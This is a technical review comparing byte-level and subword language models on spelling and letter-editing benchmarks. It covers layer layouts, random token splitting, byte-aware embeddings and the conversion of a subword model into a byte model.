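Byte-level models seem to benefit from writing in bytes as well as from reading them. Wang and colleagues connected both kinds of model to the same image encoder and trained them to answer questions about pictures. Letters in a picture reach both kinds of model in the same form, yet the byte-level models scored higher on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. The smallest byte-level model scored 35.1%, against 27.1% for the subword model, and the largest scored 42.4%, against 34.7%. These gaps are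 much smaller than those on letter edits, and the byte-level models use more computation to write text.

### What the 19-part average measures

Wang and colleagues report CUTE averages of 69.9% for the smallest subword model and 80.8% for the largest, compared with 99.2% and 99.9% for the byte-level models. Each average covers 19 tests: seven letter tasks on real words, the same seven on random strings, and five word tasks. The subword models do well on the random strings and the word tasks, which make up 12 of the 19 tests, so their averages are fairly high even though they fail most letter edits in real words.

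The largest subword model averaged 52.1% on the letter tasks with real words, 96.5% on the letter tasks with random strings and 99.0% on the word tasks.

The containment scores are also lower than raw accuracy because Wang and colleagues correct for guessing with the formula 2a − 1, where a is the fraction of correct answers. For example, the smallest subword model answered 83.6% of the letter containment questions correctly, which gives a score of 67.2%.

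Without the random strings and this adjustment, the smallest and largest subword models average 62.0% and 72.6%. These averages still cover only 12 of CUTE's original 14 tasks. Neither similarity task is among the 19 tests, so the byte-level models' near-perfect averages are not evidence that they can judge which of two words is closer in spelling.

Comparing averages across papers can therefore be misleading. On the original 14 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 75.2% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, while Wang and colleagues' largest subword model, which is smaller than Qwen, averaged 80.8%. Qwen was worse at insertion and swapping, but it deleted letters correctly 67.5% of the time, against 41.1% for the smaller model.

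### Equal parameters and equal computation

At equal size, the byte-level models used about four times as much computation in pretraining. To measure how much this matters for predicting ordinary text, Wang and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results for each kind of model:

L = E + A·M^(−α) + B·V^(−β)

Here L is the prediction error in bits per byte, M is the training computation per token or byte, and V is the amount of text in bytes. The other values come from the fit. E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation and text, and the other two terms shrink as M and V grow.

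A fixed amount of computation can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. The formula gives the balance of model size and text that minimizes error. For 10^20 arithmetic operations, close to what the smallest byte-level model used, this minimum is about 0.98 bits per byte for subword models and 1.00 for byte-level models, so subword models do slightly better.

Letter editing doesn't follow this pattern. The next table compares the largest subword model with the smallest byte-level one. The figures for text and computation follow from the published training settings. The general score is the average over 21 sets of questions, answered before fine-tuning.

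| | Subword, 3B | Byte, 200M |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.3 billion | 0.2 billion |
| Pretraining text | about 120 billion bytes | about 100 billion bytes |
| Pretraining computation | about 5.4 × 10^20 operations | about 0.9 × 10^20 operations |
| General questions | 56.8% | 47.5% |
| Average of the four letter edits | 30.7% | 99.5% |

The subword model had 16 times as many parameters, about six times as much computation and somewhat more text. It was better at general questions but trailed by almost 69 points on letter edits. Extra computation therefore can't explain the byte-level models' advantage on these tasks.

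Models of equal size were also trained on different amounts of text. Wang and colleagues describe the amounts as approximately equal, but this leaves out the effect of token superposition, which they used only for the byte-level models in this comparison. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle, 2026) describes the method. The model averages the embeddings of several neighbouring tokens into one position and predicts which tokens the next group contains, but not their order. Partway through training, it switches to ordinary prediction.

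Wang and colleagues trained the byte-level models on groups of four bytes for the first 30% of the steps. Each position covered four times as much text during those steps, so the models were trained on 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 times as much text as in ordinary training, and about 1.7 times as much as subword models of the same size. The largest subword model was still trained on more text than the smallest byte-level one, so the extra text doesn't explain the gap in the table either.

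The byte-level models had other advantages, too. Each byte's embedding included information about the sequences of five to eight bytes ending at that byte, much as in BLT. Some layers also combined information from 16 neighbouring positions, compared with four in the subword models. Wang and colleagues measured how superposition and the added embeddings affected text prediction, but they didn't separate their effects on CUTE. Superposition seems unlikely to explain the models' spelling skill, since it discards the order of the letters within each group.

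Results from Edman and Fraser suggest that none of these aids is necessary. They pretrained standard Transformers on plain bytes and on subword tokens, then trained them further only on CUTE tasks, with 500 examples of each. At about 100 million parameters, the byte-level model averaged 94.0% and the subword model 35.5%. At about 400 million, the averages were 97.5% and 46.4%. The averages cover the 12 tasks other than similarity and include no random strings, which helps explain why the subword scores are so much lower than Wang and colleagues'.

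The byte-level models' advantage was much smaller when CUTE tasks made up only 1% of the further training data and the rest was ordinary text. The smaller byte-level model then averaged 31.2%, against 23.1% for its subword counterpart, and the larger one averaged 55.8%, against 33.1%. Even the larger byte-level model inserted letters correctly only 33.6% of the time. Access to individual letters makes these edits much easier to learn, but a small model still needs training data concentrated on them.

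### Whether larger subword models would catch up

The gap between Wang and colleagues' byte-level and subword models narrows with size but remains very wide. Across the five sizes, the subword models' average score on the four letter-editing tasks rose from 15.7% to 16.9%, 20.1%, 22.6% and finally 30.7%. The byte-level models already scored above 99% at the smallest size, so their lead shrank from 84 points to 69.

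The largest models also trained for twice as many steps as the smallest, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. The improvement also seems to speed up as models grow. Roughly tripling the size from one billion to three billion parameters added 8 points, more than the entire gain from 200 million to one billion. A straight line fitted to the five results could therefore predict the scores of larger models poorly.

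Cosma, Rușeti and colleagues (2025) studied subword models on 19 artificial character tasks in *The Strawberry Problem* and found that the skills emerged late in training and then improved suddenly. This is another reason for caution, because a subword model that still fails most edits might be close to such a jump. The largest model in Wang and colleagues' series has three billion parameters, far fewer than many current models.

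In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) examined 16 larger subword models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, without training them on character tasks. For each model, they trained simple classifiers to identify properties such as a word's last letter from the model's internal activations. They used activations both at the word itself, in a sentence that contained no question about it, and at the end of a prompt requesting the property.

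Larger models didn't reliably have more letter information at the word itself, and about 70% of the information there was already in the token embeddings. They did have more at the end of the question, but only in the later layers. The baseline for the classifier was the best guess from simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. For the last letter, the classifier's accuracy at the word was 30.7 points above the baseline in the smallest model and 34.4 points above it in Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. At the end of the question, it was 25.7 points above the baseline in the smallest model and 43.4 points above it in Phi-4.

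Larger models thus don't seem to store much more information about spelling, but prompting retrieves more of it. This is consistent with the improvement in Wang and colleagues' subword models and suggests that the improvement could continue beyond three billion parameters. However, Acharya and colleagues don't establish what causes the increase, and identifying one letter is much easier than writing out an edited word. Their results don't show whether a larger subword model trained on the same tasks would come close to 99%.

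## Which layers have to work on bytes

Wang and colleagues' flat byte models made letter edits almost perfectly after training on them. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) failed most letter edits, but it had no training on them and also runs most of its layers on patches, so it's unclear how much of its weakness comes from its architecture. Edman and Fraser tested the effect of architecture by training models that differ in which layers work on bytes. The flat byte model did best in every comparison. At the larger of two sizes, hierarchical models came close to it when they trained on CUTE tasks alone, but most fell well behind when the tasks were a small part of the training data.

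### Byte-level and word-level layers

In each layer of a Transformer, attention moves information between positions and the feed-forward part works on each position separately. Edman and Fraser let each of these parts work on either bytes or words. A byte-level part processes every byte, while a word-level part processes roughly one position per word and leaves the other positions unchanged. In "the sky is blue", a word-level part works on about four positions instead of 15.

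The rule for choosing these positions comes from Slagle's *SpaceByte*, a byte-level model with larger Transformer blocks inserted among its middle layers. The rule relies on spaces, so it works well for English but not for languages that don't put spaces between words. Edman and Fraser tested only English.

They trained 12-layer models with about 100 million parameters on a billion words of text, and 24-layer models with about 400 million parameters on four billion words. Every model starts and ends with a byte-level layer, so that all the letters can get in and out. The 12-layer models with six word-level layers arrange them in four ways:

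- Early: one byte-level layer, six word-level layers, then five byte-level layers.
- Middle: three byte-level layers, six word-level layers, then three byte-level layers.
- Late: five byte-level layers, six word-level layers, then one byte-level layer.
- Interleaved: byte-level and word-level layers take turns.

Edman and Fraser call the first three layouts bottom, middle and top. The early layout is closest to BLT and to Bolmo, a hierarchical byte model made from an already trained subword model.

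After pretraining, each model trained further on one of two datasets. "Pure" contains only CUTE tasks and gives an estimate of the best score a design can reach. "Diluted" is 99% ordinary text and 1% CUTE tasks. Both contain 500 examples of each CUTE task except the two similarity tasks, for which no training data existed. Each model went through its dataset five times, so the models practised the tasks equally often in both cases.

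### Attention and feed-forward parts

The most informative comparison is between four 12-layer models. Their first and last layers work on bytes, while each part of the ten middle layers works on either words or bytes. The table shows average accuracy on the 12 CUTE tasks after Pure training.

| Ten middle layers | Word-level feed-forward | Byte-level feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level attention | 0.0 | 1.4 |
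| Byte-level attention | 64.0 | 94.0 |

The model in the bottom right is the flat byte model. Restoring only byte-level attention raised the score from 0.0% to 64.0%, while restoring only the byte-level feed-forward parts raised it to 1.4%. Attention again made the larger difference after Diluted training, where the score was 0.2% with neither restored, 3.8% with only the feed-forward parts, 23.9% with only attention and 31.2% with both.

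Attention matters because editing a word mostly means moving information between individual letters. Suppose a model has to replace every "e" with "a" in "there" and has already written "th". It has to find the letter that follows "th" in the prompt, match it to the "e" in the instruction and copy the "a". In a layer with word-level attention, most of these letters can't send or receive information, because only the position that stands for the whole word takes part. A byte-level feed-forward part doesn't help much, since it can only work on information that has already reached its position.

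Edman and Fraser conclude that byte-level attention is the main mechanism. The table supports this, but the feed-forward parts add another 30 points once attention works on bytes. The gains are large on insertions and swaps. With byte-level attention alone, the model spelled 98.6% of words correctly and got about 76% of letter deletions and substitutions right, but only 29.5% of insertions and 31.7% of swaps. The flat byte model got 91.4% of insertions and 95.4% of swaps right.

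The model with ten word-level layers scored 0.0% even on the two containment tasks, where guessing gives about 50%, so it hadn't learned to answer in the expected form. Its score therefore partly reflects a failure to learn the tasks from a few thousand examples, and doesn't measure how well such a model could handle letters.

### Where the word-level layers go

The next table compares the layouts at 12 layers. The last two columns show the average scores after Pure training for the four letter edits and the four word edits, respectively, calculated from the individual task scores.

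| Word-level layers | Pure | Diluted | Letter edits, Pure | Word edits, Pure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (flat) | 94.0 | 31.2 | 96 | 87 |
| Six, early | 78.5 | 23.0 | 82 | 66 |
| Six, middle* | 37.8 | 15.1 | 78 | 1 |
| Six, late | 16.6 | 27.4 | 28 | 0 |
| Six, interleaved* | 10.2 | 15.2 | 22 | 0 |
| Eight, middle | 27.1 | 14.0 | 63 | 1 |
| Ten, middle | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Subword model | 35.5 | 23.1 | not given | not given |

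The asterisks mark a conflict in the source. Edman and Fraser's summary gives the middle layout 37.8% on Pure and the interleaved layout 10.2%, but their task-by-task results swap the two scores.

The early layout was the best hierarchical one on Pure. Edman and Fraser suggest that a Transformer's later layers do the task-specific work, so a model that has to edit letters benefits most when those layers work on bytes. The late layout did better on Diluted, so the early layout's advantage seems to depend on training that concentrates on the tasks.

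They also report that the differences between layouts are similar on letter tasks and word tasks. They suspect this is because a byte-level model has to carry out a word edit as a series of byte operations. But the Pure scores in the table differ greatly between letter edits and word edits. The "six, middle" model scored 78% on letter edits, close to the early model's 82%, yet its overall average was 40 points lower. It lost most of those points on word edits and on the containment questions, where it scored at most 5.2% even though guessing gives 50%.

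The averages therefore exaggerate how much these layouts hurt letter editing. A model with eight word-level layers out of 12 still got 63% of the letter edits right. The model with ten word-level layers got 54%, even after Edman and Fraser restored its byte-level attention. Two extra byte-level layers thus helped letter edits as much as byte-level attention throughout the network. Word edits may have been harder because the model has to copy a whole sentence byte by byte while keeping track of its position.

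### Twenty-four layers

At the larger size, the differences on Pure nearly disappeared. Every hierarchical model scored at least 87.5%, while the flat model scored 97.5% and the subword model 46.4%. On Diluted, the hierarchical models ranged from 17.8% to 51.2%, compared with 55.8% for the flat model and 33.1% for the subword model.

The table gives each hierarchical model's Pure score, then its Diluted score. Models in the first column have 18 word-level layers and six byte-level ones. In the second column, six of those 18 layers have byte-level attention but keep their word-level feed-forward parts. Models in the third column have 12 word-level and 12 byte-level layers.

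| Layout | 18 word-level | 12 word-level, 6 with byte-level attention | 12 word-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 92.0 / 17.8 | 93.0 / 40.4 | 96.3 / 30.5 |
| Middle | 91.6 / 26.4 | 96.0 / 38.5 | 94.3 / 40.7 |
| Late* | 91.4 / 38.7 | 87.5 / 38.2 | 91.7 / 51.2 |
| Interleaved* | 91.8 / 44.3 | 92.6 / 43.0 | 95.9 / 43.1 |

A second conflict, also marked with asterisks, is that the task-by-task results appear to swap the Diluted averages of the late and interleaved layouts. The conclusions below hold whichever labelling is correct.

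The model most like BLT, with 18 early word-level layers, reached 92.0% on Pure and got about 91% of the letter edits right. A hierarchical design therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning to edit letters, which is hard to reconcile with Edman and Fraser's broader claim that the hierarchy itself limits what these models can do with characters. The hierarchy seems instead to limit how easily they learn it. On Diluted, with the same number of examples, this model scored 17.8%, about 15 points below the subword model.

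Even so, a low Diluted score can reflect more than poor letter editing. The BLT-like model spelled only 10.8% of words correctly and was at chance on both containment tasks, so it had barely learned the tasks. BLT itself, which is about 20 times as large and had far more pretraining, spelled almost perfectly without any training on the tasks. The subword model's lead is also hard to interpret, because Edman and Fraser report only its average score, and much of the lead may come from spelling and word tasks.

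Byte-level attention again made a difference, though only in some layouts. Adding it to six layers raised the Diluted score from 17.8% to 40.4% in the early layout and from 26.4% to 38.5% in the middle one, but made no real difference in the late and interleaved layouts. All six layers come after the word-level ones in the early layout, three do in the middle layout, and none do in the late layout. So the extra attention may help mainly when it comes after the word-level processing, close to where the model writes its answer.

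Developers also have to decide whether a deeper model needs more byte-level layers. Slagle used more of them in deeper models, while Minixhofer and colleagues kept the number constant in Bolmo. Edman and Fraser's results support using more. Going from 6 to 12 raised the Diluted score by 12 to 14 points in three of the four layouts and left it about the same in the fourth.

Size didn't make up for a poor layout at this scale. Averaged over Pure and Diluted, the 12-layer flat model scored 62.6% with roughly an eighth of the computation of the 24-layer models that placed 18 word-level layers early (54.9%) or in the middle (59.0%). All of these models are tiny by current standards. Edman and Fraser acknowledge that some hierarchical designs might catch up with the flat one after more training, and the narrow range of Pure scores at 24 layers also suggests they might.

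### Evidence from other byte-level models

*Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (Maliyawala and Lisal, 2026) tests a hierarchical byte model with very little byte-level attention. The 351-million-parameter model turns each patch of four bytes into a single vector without attention, runs 26 layers on the patches, and generates bytes with a two-layer decoder. Each decoder layer can attend to a window of 64 bytes, including bytes in earlier patches, so the two layers together can reach 127 bytes back. The subword baseline has the same 26-layer core, and both models were trained on the same ten billion bytes in the same order.

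Their test covers 12 letter tasks, such as naming the letter at a given position, counting letters and reversing a word. After fine-tuning on 200 examples of each task, the byte-level model scored 53.7% and the subword model 40.0%. With only five worked examples in the prompt, the models scored 20.8% and 17.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier studies also found that byte access made the most difference after training on the tasks.

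Two layers of byte-level attention were thus enough for an advantage over subword tokens, but they aren't enough in every model. Edman and Fraser's model with ten word-level layers also had only two byte-level attention layers, and it scored zero. The score of 53.7% is also far below the near-perfect scores of flat byte models on CUTE. Maliyawala and Lisal didn't train a flat model, so we can't tell from their study how much the patches lowered the score and how much the difficulty of the tasks did. They trained each model only once, and the subword model's tokens were unusually short, at 3.4 bytes on average, which probably helped it with letters.

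Wang and colleagues looked for word-like units inside a flat byte model. They asked their one-billion-parameter model to copy short strings of English words with the spaces removed, and recorded which input bytes it attended to. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and several consecutive output bytes attended to the same position. The model had apparently learned to collect the letters of a word in one place, although nothing in its design or the input marked where words end.

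Wang and colleagues then made some of the byte-level model's 28 layers work on patches, without retraining it. A smaller byte-level model divided the text into patches of about four bytes, and the chosen layers received only the average of each patch. Performance on downstream tasks stayed close to normal when layers 21 to 27 worked on patches. It recovered clearly only when the patch layers began at around layer 17 or later, so the earlier layers seem to need individual bytes. The same treatment damaged a subword model almost wherever it was applied.

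This agrees with Edman and Fraser's finding that word-level layers do less harm late in the network than early when CUTE tasks are only a small part of the training. But good performance on general tasks doesn't guarantee that a model can still edit letters. Edman and Fraser's 24-layer flat model averaged 45.8% and the BLT-like one 46.0% on three general tests, which covered science questions, everyday physical reasoning and predicting the last word of a passage. On Diluted CUTE, the two models were 38 points apart.

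### Speed, memory and the interleaved compromise

The table shows speed and memory use for the 24-layer models relative to the flat byte model. Memory use during inference was practically the same for all of them.

| Model | Training speed | Generation speed | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat byte model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 word-level layers | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| 12 word-level, 6 with byte-level attention | 1.72 | 1.62 | 0.52 |
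| 18 word-level layers | 2.04 | 1.87 | 0.47 |
| Subword model | 3.21 | 3.62 | 0.52 |

The position of the word-level layers doesn't affect training time or memory use, so a better layout can improve scores without increasing either. For developers who need to reduce both, Edman and Fraser recommend interleaving. An interleaved model with 18 word-level layers trains twice as fast as the flat one and uses less than half the memory. It scored 91.8% on Pure and, depending on which set of results is right, 44.3% or 38.7% on Diluted. Either Diluted score is more than 20 points above the BLT-like model's, which takes the same resources to run, and more than 10 points below the flat model's.

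Edman and Fraser also argue that interleaved models improve faster with size. By their figures, the average of the Pure and Diluted scores rose by 55.4 points between the 12-layer interleaved model and the 24-layer one with 18 word-level layers, but by only 4.1 points for the early layout. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the small interleaved model started so low that it had much more room to improve, and its gain was only about 39 points if the task-by-task results are right. The late layout did about as well as the interleaved one at 24 layers, so the case for interleaving in particular isn't settled.

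The flat model is the only layout in the study with more byte-level layers than word-level ones. Edman and Fraser expect that a 12-layer model with only two or four word-level layers would edit letters nearly as well as a flat model but would be nearly as slow.

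## Subword models given information about spelling

Byte-level models read the letters of a word and also write their answers one letter at a time, so either ability could explain why they edit letters so well after training. One way to separate the two is to give a subword model information about how its tokens are spelled. If that model edited letters as well as a byte-level one, good editing would not require reading or writing bytes. Two methods of this kind, StochasTok and Spelling Bee Embeddings, improve subword models on letter tasks. But most of the tests only require the model to pick an option or name a letter, and nobody appears to have compared either method with a byte-level model on the same tasks.

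### How StochasTok splits tokens

A subword vocabulary usually allows several ways to divide a word, but the tokenizer always produces the same one. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster et al., 2025) varies the division at random during training. For each token in the vocabulary, it first lists every way to cut the token into two pieces that are also tokens. It then tokenizes the text as usual and repeatedly replaces a randomly chosen token with one of its listed pairs. The number of repetitions is p times the number of tokens in the text, where p is normally 0.1. A chosen token with no valid pair, such as a single letter, stays as it is.

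If a small vocabulary contains "h", "u", "g", "hu", "ug" and "hug", the token "hug" can be split into "h" and "ug", or "hu" and "g". A later step might split "ug" into "u" and "g", so that the model receives all three letters separately. Most words stay whole, because a text of 100 tokens gets only ten steps. Over the whole training text, though, all four versions of "hug" appear in similar sentences, so the model can learn that they are the same word.

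Sims and colleagues found signs of this inside the model. The vectors for different ways of splitting the same word grew closer together from layer to layer, which didn't happen in a model trained on ordinary tokens.

Repeatedly splitting tokens in two cannot produce some divisions of a word, even when every piece is a token. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, give the example of "revolution" divided into "re", "vol" and "ution". The first split would have to leave either "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary. The researchers designed alternatives that can produce every division and sample them more evenly.

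### Results on LangGame and CUTE

Sims and colleagues compared four versions of a 50-million-parameter model. They pretrained one on ordinary tokens, one with StochasTok and one with BPE-dropout, an older method that randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges. The fourth had no pretraining. They then fine-tuned all four on letter tasks for 3,000 steps, using ordinary tokens. Any advantage of StochasTok therefore had to come from pretraining.

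LangGame, a test introduced with StochasTok, has six kinds of question with four options each. For example, the model might have to choose which of "reason", "step", "continent" and "their" has the most n's. Other questions are about which word ends with "ad" or which is longest. The StochasTok model quickly reached almost perfect accuracy. BPE-dropout gave only part of the benefit, and the other two models never reached high accuracy.

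The 10,000 fine-tuning questions use only 1,000 common words, so each word appears as an option about 40 times. The model pretrained on ordinary tokens did poorly even though it had many chances to learn about these words.

StochasTok also helped a 275-million-parameter model and models that had already finished pretraining. The 50-million-parameter model learned LangGame almost perfectly after about 2,000 more training steps on ordinary text with random token splits. Sims and colleagues trained GPT-2 this way for 7,000 steps and got a large improvement. The same amount of further training with ordinary tokens didn't help GPT-2, so the improvement came from the splits rather than the extra text.

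Sims and colleagues took all eight letter tasks from CUTE, generated new questions for fine-tuning, and turned every task into multiple choice. A model answers an item correctly if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

This makes the tasks much easier than in the original benchmark. In inverse spelling, the wrong options are other common words, so the first letter of "t h e r e" may be enough to find the answer. For the edits, the wrong options are versions of the right answer with letters replaced or rearranged. The model has to recognize "thr" as "there" without its e's, but doesn't have to write it.

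StochasTok also clearly beat the other three models on these tasks, but Sims and colleagues show the scores only as graphs. Steger and colleagues, whose team includes Sims, give numbers for a model of the same size on seven of the tasks, leaving out swapping. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. The rate is the number of splits per token, and the usual setting is 0.1.

| Split rate in pretraining | Fine-tuned on ordinary tokens | Fine-tuned with StochasTok, rate 1 |
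|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 71 |
| 0.1 | 73 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 87 |

At the usual setting, pretraining with StochasTok added 11 points, and also splitting tokens during fine-tuning added another seven. The best model still chose the wrong answer on 13% of the items. After training on letter edits, Wang and colleagues' smallest byte-level model got more than 99% of them right, but it had four times as many parameters and took a different test, so the two results can't be compared directly.

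The benefit may also shrink in larger models. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on LangGame, and it scored 94.0% with ordinary tokens and 94.8% to 95.0% with StochasTok, a difference of four or five questions out of 500. The model was pretrained with only ordinary tokens, but it had evidently learned enough about spelling to answer such questions after fine-tuning. LangGame doesn't test whether StochasTok would help a model of this size write edited words.

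### Splitting the question as well

In another experiment, which bears more directly on whether access to the letters matters, Steger and colleagues split the test questions into tokens at random but kept the answers in ordinary tokens. Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned only on ordinary tokens, scored 94.0% on ordinary questions and 29.8 points lower on split ones. After fine-tuning on fully random splits, it scored 92.8% on ordinary questions and about six points higher on split ones.

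The parameters and the possible answers were the same in both conditions, so the six-point difference must come from how the question was split. Random splits expose more of the letters. The model had also practised on random splits, which could have put it at a disadvantage on questions split the ordinary way, but no model in the comparison scored above 96.2% on those. Letters in the input therefore seem to help even a model that has learned a good deal about spelling, at least when it only has to choose a word.

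Splitting the questions hurt the performance of Steger and colleagues' model until it was trained on split text. This helps explain why Llama 3.3 improved only modestly at letter edits when Edman and colleagues forced it to read English one byte at a time.

### What the random splits cost

At its usual splitting rate, StochasTok makes the training text at most 10% longer, while using bytes makes it about four times as long. StochasTok adds no length when the model is in use, because the text is then in ordinary tokens. Sims and colleagues found no drop in performance on standard language tests.

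A higher rate made the model worse for general use, at least before fine-tuning. Steger and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. At a pretraining rate of 0.5, the setting that did best on letters, perplexity on ordinarily tokenized text rose from 29.8 to 53.1, and accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 37.8% to 33.0%. Part of the reason is that the model had also learned to predict split versions of words, which left less probability for the ordinary tokens.

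### Adding a token's bytes to its vector

Spelling Bee Embeddings leave the tokens whole and change the vector that stands for each one. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, average the usual token vector with a second vector built from the token's bytes:

c(t) = (1/α) · Σ R(bᵢ, i), for i = 1 to 16

e(t) = (v(t) + c(t)) / 2

Here v(t) is the ordinary vector for token t, and bᵢ is the vector for its i-th byte, from a table of 256 vectors learned in training. The function R rotates bᵢ according to the byte's position in the token. The constant α scales the sum so that it is typically about as long as v(t). The sum uses only the first 16 bytes, and null bytes pad shorter tokens to that length.

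Without the rotation, "there" and "three" would have the same byte sum because they contain the same letters. The rotation makes the two e's in "there" contribute differently from those in "three", so the model can in principle recover the order of the letters.

The method adds 256 vectors to the model and almost no computation, and it does not lengthen the token sequence. Rabe and colleagues trained pairs of models with and without it on the same data in the same order. They tested the largest pair, with 918 million parameters per model, on three tasks involving letters, with three worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. Only exact matches counted as correct.

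| Task | Ordinary embeddings | Spelling Bee Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 12.6 | 27.4 |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| Write the word backwards | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With 2,450 items in each of the first two tasks, these improvements are unlikely to be due to chance, but the scores are low. About a tenth of the letters in English words are e's, so a model that always answered "e" would do roughly as well at naming letters as the ordinary model did. In the counting task, always giving the most common answer would probably beat 27.4%, unless Rabe and colleagues balanced the answers.

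On the reversal task, both models wrote the word forwards, for example "wheat" instead of "taehw". Rabe and colleagues conclude that the embeddings help a model recognize letters but not manipulate them in sequence. That may be right, but a model of this size, without training on the task, might also have failed to work it out from three examples. Even the much larger byte-level models BLT and AU-Net 2 failed most letter edits without training on them.

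### Better prediction with the wrong spellings

Rabe and colleagues were mainly interested in how well the models predict ordinary text. They estimate that the new embeddings help about as much as 8% more training computation would. In the largest models, the prediction error fell from 2.912 to 2.897.

Their checks suggest that most of this gain has little to do with spelling. When they gave each token the bytes of another randomly chosen token, the error was 2.901, so nearly three-quarters of the improvement remained. When they left out the positions, the error was 2.899. They report only the prediction error for these variants, so it's unclear how much each part contributes to counting or naming letters.

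An earlier study, *Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021), found that giving subword models information about characters barely changed their learning curve. It also found that the embeddings of GPT-2 and RoBERTa already held enough information to spell up to a third of their vocabularies. Ordinary text prediction seems to teach a model about as much spelling as it needs to predict text, which is less than it needs to edit letters.

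### Reading letters and writing them

StochasTok gives a model knowledge of spelling that it has to remember, because it sees the letters only occasionally in training. Spelling Bee Embeddings instead give the model a form of access to the spelling, because every token comes with information about its bytes, though blended into a single vector.

Cosma and colleagues tried a third way, adding a small network that processes the characters separately. In every layer of the main model, each token can attend to its own characters and to those of earlier tokens.

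| Model | Letters in the input during use | Units it writes |
|---|---|---|
| StochasTok | Not normally | Subword tokens |
| Spelling Bee Embeddings | Blended into one vector per token | Subword tokens |
| Cosma and colleagues' model | A separate vector for each letter | Subword tokens |
| Flat byte model | A separate position for each letter | Bytes |

All three subword designs still choose their output from a fixed list of tokens. To delete the "c" from "molecule", for example, Steger and colleagues' models have to favor the answer "m", "ole", "ule". Even a model that receives every letter of "molecule" as input must have learned how those output tokens are spelled. Spelling Bee Embeddings don't help with this, because they change only the input. StochasTok may help somewhat, since the model also predicts the smaller pieces during pretraining.

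Subword vocabularies contain single letters, so a model can write letter by letter if its training encourages it to. Cosma and colleagues' main experiments use an artificial vocabulary of whole words and single characters, with nothing in between, so the model has to write an edited word one character at a time. An ordinary model with this vocabulary learned the character tasks only late in training, and later still when the vocabulary was larger. With the additional network, the model learned them early regardless of vocabulary size. Being able to write single letters was therefore not enough for the model to learn quickly when it couldn't also read them.

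Reading letters isn't always enough either. In Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, T5-small could reliably reverse strings containing new tokens only when it both read and wrote characters. Writing characters made little difference on unscrambling, where the answer is a real word. So letter-by-letter output seems to matter most when the answer is an unfamiliar string, as it usually is in CUTE's edits. But T5-small is a very small model, and a larger one might have learned the spellings of its output tokens well enough not to need letter-by-letter output.

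In *Learning to Look Inside*, Pinter, Stent and colleagues (2021) added one component to a subword model that turns characters into vectors and another that turns the model's internal vectors back into characters. They report better results on classifying and labelling text, especially nonstandard English, but those tasks don't require a model to edit letters.

### The comparison with byte-level models

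The closest thing to a direct comparison is an arithmetic test by Sims and colleagues. They trained 50-million-parameter models to add two whole numbers of up to 1,000 and write the answer with its digits reversed. A model that read single characters and a StochasTok model, which read subwords with random splits, both became almost perfect, while the models with ordinary tokens and BPE-dropout improved slowly. But there are only about a thousand such numbers, each with at most four digits, whereas a language model has to learn the spelling of tens of thousands of tokens.

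The published scores don't show whether bytes are necessary for letter tasks, because the models were trained and tested differently. The StochasTok models chose among options after fine-tuning, the Spelling Bee models wrote short answers without fine-tuning, and the byte-level models that scored above 99% wrote out whole edited words after training on the task. Even a perfect score on LangGame wouldn't show whether a model could write "thebreb". The low Spelling Bee scores also don't show that spelling information in the input is not enough, because Rabe and colleagues didn't train their models on letter tasks.

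A fair test would take a byte-level model and a subword model given spelling information, fine-tune both on the same edits, and require both to write the answers. Minixhofer and colleagues ran this kind of test on a subword model and a byte-level model converted from it, but their subword model learned about letters only from its training text.

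## Converting a finished subword model to bytes

Developers can turn a finished subword model into a byte-level one by changing how it reads and writes text and then training it further. The two versions share most of their parameters and knowledge, so comparing them is a good way to see what bytes add. Two teams have tested such pairs on CUTE. Bolmo, a hierarchical byte model based on Olmo 3 7B, scored 78.6%, compared with 56.9% for the original. But the original reached 72.9% after training on the same data without switching to bytes, so most of the gain came from the data. Converting Qwen3.8-27B into a flat byte model raised its score from 75.2% to 84.0%. The converted model was much better at most letter edits but lost some knowledge of Chinese characters.

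### What the two versions have in common

Byte-level and subword models from different developers are hard to compare because they differ in size, training data and much else. Matched pairs trained from scratch avoid this problem, but training is expensive, so the models tend to be weak. For example, AU-Net 2 and its subword counterpart did so badly on letter edits that byte access had little chance to make a difference. Conversion starts from a strong model and takes much less training. Minixhofer and colleagues estimate that the main part of Bolmo's training took less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget.

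Bolmo has 7.63 billion parameters and Olmo 3 has 7.30 billion. Most of Bolmo's computation happens in layers taken from Olmo 3, and these layers still work in much the same way after conversion. Minixhofer and colleagues showed this by taking a version of Olmo 3 trained to follow instructions, subtracting the base model's weights from its weights, and adding the difference to Bolmo. Without any extra training, Bolmo's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the instruction-following Olmo's 66.9%.

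A converted model uses bytes and has had more training than the original. If the extra training includes letter tasks, the original model might have improved just as much from the same data. Testing this requires a continued-training control, which is the original subword model trained further on the same data.

### How Olmo 3 became Bolmo

Bolmo gives each byte a vector and adds Olmo's embedding for the longest token that ends at that byte. The vector for the last letter of "there" can therefore include Olmo's embedding for the whole word. A recurrent layer then processes these vectors in order, keeping a running summary of what came before. Bolmo passes the vector at the end of each patch to Olmo's original layers. Four more recurrent layers combine the output of those layers with the byte vectors and predict the next byte.

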